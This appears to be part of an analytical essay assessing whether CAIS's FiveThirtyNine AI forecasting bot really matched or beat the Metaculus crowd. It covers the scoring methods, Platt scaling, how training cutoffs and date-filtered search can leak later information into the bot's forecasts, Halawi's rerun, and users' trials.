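Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving its professionals and the bots the same questions before anyone knows the answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of top bots scored −20.03 against the professionals, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer, or about 0.3% less probability. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking of individuals, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

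Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people in the same tournament. On August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the summer cup, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five bots in the top ten. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now considered them close. (He has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

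Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, went further in November. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, though the Metaculus results fit "equal" better than "beat". Alexander also estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialized systems. He was less sure about conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because the election has only one result, so nobody sees what the market would have done after the other.

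## Did tests show that FiveThirtyNine forecast well?

None of these later results concern FiveThirtyNine. CAIS published only one test of the bot, the retrodiction on 177 Metaculus questions. Phan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 87.7% ± 1.4 for the bot and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

CAIS did not say what it meant by accuracy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* defines it as the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%. A LessWrong commenter guessed that CAIS had averaged the probabilities each forecaster gave to whatever happened. The crowd's Brier score of 0.0952 on these questions favours the first reading. When a well-calibrated forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) and the expected probability on the actual outcome is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), so a well-calibrated crowd with that Brier score would have had an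 accuracy of about 81% on the commenter's reading. Being on the right side of 50% for 154 of the 177 questions gives 87.0%.

If accuracy counts correct calls, the bot's lead of 0.7 points amounts to about one question. The ±1.4 probably describes how much the bot's five runs on each question varied, because having only 177 questions gives a larger standard error of about 2.5 points. Some of that uncertainty cancels out when the bot and the crowd answer the same questions, but a lead of one question could still easily be luck.

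Counting correct calls is also a crude way to judge probabilities, since a correct forecast counts the same at 51% as at 99%. The Brier score accounts for confidence, and on that measure the bot did slightly worse than the crowd. Metaculus gives the bot's score as 0.0999. It improved to 0.0934, better than the crowd's score, only after Platt scaling.

Both scores are low, which suggests that many of the questions had fairly clear answers. In the test of Halawi's pipeline, the crowd scored 0.149.

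### Platt scaling and the crowd

Platt scaling corrects a forecaster who is consistently too cautious or too bold. Alur and colleagues suspect that language models become cautious in the later stages of training, when developers reward them for answers that people like. In one of their examples, a model had to forecast whether a swimming record would still stand about a month later. It calculated that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknowns.

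The correction is easiest to follow in odds:

new odds = *d* × (old odds)^*a*

An *a* greater than 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, while *d* moves them all up or down. The analyst picks the values that would have given the best scores on past forecasts. Suppose *a* is 2 and *d* is 1 (illustrative values, not CAIS's). A forecast of 80% has odds of 4, which become 16, or 94%. A forecast of 60% becomes 69%, and a forecast of 50% doesn't change. For the 80% forecast, the correction improves the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.003 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.64 to 0.89 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the average score on such forecasts only if events that the forecaster puts at 80% happen more often than that.

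The gain from the correction also depends on which past forecasts the analyst fits it to. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1140 without the correction. Fitting it on other questions from the same benchmark improved the score to 0.1071, but fitting it on an older set of questions improved it only to 0.1104, about half the gain. CAIS's bot gained 0.0065 from Platt scaling, and with half that gain it would have scored worse than the crowd.

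FutureSearch objected that CAIS had rescaled the bot's forecasts but not the crowd's, and asked whether the bot would still have won if CAIS had rescaled both. This is a good objection, because combined human forecasts can also be too cautious. Alur and colleagues wrote that a fair comparison arguably requires rescaling both sides. When they did so, the superforecasters' predictions scored best with *a* at 1.72, which moves forecasts substantially away from 50%. Rescaling might have helped the Metaculus crowd less, but an improvement of 0.002 would have put it back ahead of the bot.

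### Did the model already know the answers?

CAIS relied on GPT-4o having no information about events after October 2023. Danny Halawi pointed out that the model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which was also the subject of a Metaculus question. That happened in late October, so it contradicts the stated cutoff only if the cutoff means the start of the month. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, found better evidence. Astral Codex Ten reports that when he questioned the model, it seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023.

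A model may also fail to give information that was in its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the researchers asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that this could have been a guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a possible visit. Still, a model's failure to answer a question about a recent event doesn't prove that its training data contain nothing about the event.

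Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, but data collected later on users' preferences can add newer facts. *Pitfalls* recommends leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the first test question. A few weeks of extra knowledge would mostly have helped FiveThirtyNine with questions that resolved in late 2023, so how much it raised the score depends on how many of the 177 questions resolved then.

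### Did the search give them away?

The search could leak later information into forecasts for questions from any month. A critic on LessWrong searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of CAIS's example, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024.

The critic assumed that CAIS had some further safeguard, and wrote that its results were very likely inflated if it did not. One of the makers replied on Manifold that the team had been more careful than commenters were implying. The critic then read the code and posted an update acknowledging that it checks date tags. But the tags the critic listed record when a publisher first put a page online. The Iran article's tag gave the 2022 date, so the article would have passed.

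CAIS's other safeguard, discarding articles that obviously contained later information, might have caught it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* says such a filter can miss subtle leaks and can also make the past look easier to predict than it was. Suppose a publisher reported in January that a deal was nearly certain, then updated the article in March to say the deal had collapsed. People forecasting in January would have read the misleading original, but the filter would discard the updated page, so the bot would read neither version.

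El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported the first large audit of this problem in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with Google's date filter set to exclude anything from after the question opened. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major leakage, meaning later information that strongly pointed to the answer or settled part of it. For 41%, at least one page revealed the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

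They also measured how leakage affects scores. They took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page that revealed the answer, and gave them to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. With only clean pages, the model scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With the pages containing major leakage, its score improved to 0.108, so leaked answers can make a mediocre forecaster look excellent.

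The audit tested search engines, not FiveThirtyNine, which may have read far fewer than 100 pages per question and so had fewer chances of a leak. With cutoffs in 2021, 46% of Google's pages contained some later information, compared with 27% for 2025, because older pages have had longer to pick up updates. CAIS ran its test within a year of the events, which should have reduced leaks. But the audit also found pages that would get past a check of date tags. One listed its last update as 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

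Leakage rates also differ so much between systems that another system's rate can't be used to estimate FiveThirtyNine's. When Alur and colleagues removed every forecast flagged for possible leakage, their system's Brier score only rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when they tried gpt-oss-120b as the base model on another set of questions, 17% of its searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. gpt-oss-120b got the best score of any model they tried, but they dismissed the result as illusory.

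Search results can leak information even when the pages contain no later facts. *Pitfalls* reports that a search for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 outbreak, gave prominent results about the city's virology institute. A bot could also find the crowd's forecast on a prediction site and copy it, which would make a comparison with the crowd circular. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets for this reason.

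### Halawi's rerun

All this shows only that CAIS's result could be too good. The most direct evidence on whether it was comes from Halawi, who reran the released code and reported the results on X within days of the launch. The 324 questions had all opened after November 2023, which largely avoided the problem with GPT-4o's cutoff. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141.

The 0.195 is about twice CAIS's 0.0999, but the two scores can't be compared directly because they come from different sets of questions, as in the example of the coins and dice. The crowd's score also worsened, from 0.0952 on CAIS's questions to 0.141 on Halawi's, so Halawi's were harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that ForecastBench now adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions.

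The valid comparison is between the bot and the crowd on the same questions. In CAIS's test, before Platt scaling, the bot trailed the crowd by 0.005. In Halawi's, it trailed by 0.054, about the same as the gap between the bot and someone who always says 50%. Platt scaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065 in CAIS's test, and a similar improvement in Halawi's would have made little difference. Halawi's rerun was also a retrodiction using CAIS's own search code, so any leakage through the search would have helped the bot there too.

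Halawi's result also has weaknesses. Halawi, who had built a competing system, published it in a social media thread without fully describing the method. One LessWrong commenter thought the score was so bad that someone else should check the rerun before anyone relied on it. A check would have been worthwhile, although a gap this large over 324 questions is hard to explain by chance.

A live test would have avoided these arguments. Metaculus staff invited CAIS to enter a single-prompt bot in the site's tournament and offered to pay for the model calls. Bots were still well behind the best human forecasters there. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the team of top bots scored −11.3 against professional forecasters in the third quarter of 2024, when CAIS launched FiveThirtyNine. But professionals are harder to beat than the crowd, so this is only indirect evidence about CAIS's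 claim.

### What users found

Many people tested the bot by typing in their own questions. One LessWrong user asked whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. At least one of these probabilities must be wrong, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

A physicist who posted a longer series of trials on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the Iran question to see how stable the answers were. Five runs for 2030 gave 30% four times and 33% once. Five runs for 2090 gave 30%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 60%. Variation between runs could explain some of the contradictions between dates. But it can't easily explain the answers Astral Codex Ten got about Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras. The bot gave a 35% chance that Próspera would have 1,000 residents in 2027, and the same chance that it would have 100,000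 in 2028. The bot had cited many articles about Próspera but hadn't found its current population.

The physicist also tried to find out what the articles contributed. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, the bot gave 18%. ChatGPT gave 20% with the same prompt but no articles, and 35% with a plain request for an analysis and a probability. For a Chinese moon landing before 2050, the answers were 85%, 70% and 85%, in the same order. On Taiwan, the prompt seemed to matter but the articles didn't, while on the moon landing the full bot gave the same answer as the plain request. Each version was run only once, so differences of this size could be noise. Commentators had also discussed both of these long-range questions for years, so GPT-4o had plenty of relevant training data. Questions that depend on the previous month's news would test the search more fairly.

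In mid-September 2024, the physicist tried the bot on ten questions that were about to close. It gave Jimmy Carter a 35% chance of reaching 100, even after being told the date and that Carter was still alive, while Manifold's traders gave him 95%. Carter turned 100 two weeks later. The bot also gave a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube before October, while the Metaculus crowd gave 2%. These are bad misses, but CAIS had already said that the bot did poorly on questions close to resolving.

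Trials like these can reveal faults, but they are a poor measure of how common those faults are, because people try odd questions and post the funniest answers. Most of the questions also couldn't be scored yet because their outcomes weren't known. A bot can give contradictory forecasts about 2090 and still do well on typical Metaculus questions. Still, the trials make CAIS's result more surprising, since a bot that overlooks a town's population or the number of days left seems likely to lose points on ordinary questions too.

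### What the makers meant by superhuman

Phan and colleagues replied to some of the criticism by saying that "superhuman" meant "around crowd level in accuracy". The announcement on CAIS's site called FiveThirtyNine "a superhuman AI forecasting bot", while the copies on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum called it "an AI forecasting bot".

FutureSearch proposed a stricter definition, under which a superhuman forecaster must consistently beat the crowd on a large number of randomly chosen questions from a good platform. Matching the crowd would count only as human-level. A commenter thought this unfair because the crowd already forecasts better than nearly everyone in it. FutureSearch replied that a few enthusiastic individuals perform at about the crowd's level, so the standard shouldn't be much lower. Later evidence supports a high standard. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting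 Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best scores looked better than the crowd's but were still significantly worse than those of a group of experts.

On Halawi's questions, FiveThirtyNine fell well short even of CAIS's own definition. CAIS also claimed, more modestly, that the bot forecast better than experienced individuals. FutureSearch thought this could be true of AI forecasters at the time, but considered it very unlikely that any forecast nearly as well as the crowd. Neither CAIS's published scores nor Halawi's can show whether the bot beat experienced individuals, because both compare it only with the crowd.
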